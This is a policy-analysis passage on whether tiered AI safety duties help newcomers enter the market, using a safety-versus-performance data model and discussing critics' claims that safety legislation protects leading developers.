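*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a reason to expect new companies to benefit from lighter scrutiny. An established developer risks its reputation if its model behaves badly, so it must give up some performance for safety. A newcomer attracts less attention from the public and regulators, so it can concentrate more on performance.

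Jagadeesan and colleagues model an established company and a newcomer, each with a set of training examples. Each company chooses what share of its examples to label for performance and what share to label for safety, picking the mix that performs best without exceeding its limit on unsafe behaviour. The newcomer has a looser limit. They then calculate how much data the newcomer needs to perform as well as the established company.

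If the newcomer has no safety limit at all, the amount it needs grows more slowly as the established company's data increase:

*newcomer's data needed ∝ (established company's data)^c*

If one parameter is set to a value from research on language models, *c* falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0. If the established company then collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer would need 16 times as much in the first stage, 8 times as much in the second and no additional data in the third. By then, safety constrains the established company's performance more than a lack of data does.

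The advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer also has to meet a strict safety limit. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the difference between the two companies' limits by how much better the newcomer could perform if both had unlimited data. If the established company has unlimited data, each halving of this difference multiplies the data the newcomer needs, by about 8 at first and by about 15 later. If a buyer held both companies to the same standard, the newcomer would lose the advantage completely.

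The model therefore supports the claim that tiered duties can make it easier to enter the market. But the newcomer succeeds partly by being less safe and has little reason to pay for tests that nobody requires. Tiered duties could spread sales across more companies while leaving most of the testing to the largest ones. A buyer that wants small suppliers to test as well would have to fund or share their tests.

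This simplified model uses linear regression in place of real language models. It leaves out computing and audit costs, both of which could keep newcomers from entering the market. It also assumes that making a language model safer reduces its performance. Tsoy, by contrast, assumes that developers can add safety data without making a language model less useful, so the two models may describe different kinds of safety work.

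### Do safety rules protect established developers?

Critics suspect that leading developers support safety rules because the rules would protect them from competition. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI already have the capital, data centres, engineers, lawyers and political access to handle complicated requirements. It adds that forcing every competitor to slow down and pay for audits would keep the leading companies ahead.

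The competition-policy researcher Max von Thun sees a conflict of interest in AI safety legislation. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) discusses his concern in the context of cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which are eroding the big US developers' commercial advantage. A company with little protection from cheaper rivals has more to gain from rules that those rivals would struggle to meet.

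Some developers have made sacrifices for safety before any law required them to. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some evidence that he is sincere about safety, but a sincere company can still benefit from the rules it proposes. A requirement that helps Anthropic could also prevent a serious accident, so a company's self-interest does not make a rule bad.

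The details of a rule matter more than who supports it. A $1 million annual audit for every developer above 10^25 operations would fit the critics' account quite well. The FRONTIER Act's audit duties fit it less well, because they apply to the companies the critics accuse of wanting protection. Those companies could still gain if the new demand for audits made evaluators too expensive for everyone else, or if buyers began requiring the same audits from small suppliers.

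If the bill became law, researchers could compare developers just above the $1 billion spending limit with those just below it. Slower growth among those just above the limit, or many developers keeping their spending just below it, would suggest that the audits were a real burden on mid-sized companies. Sales figures would not show whether testing had become more concentrated, so researchers would also have to count the tests that developers on each side of the limit ran.
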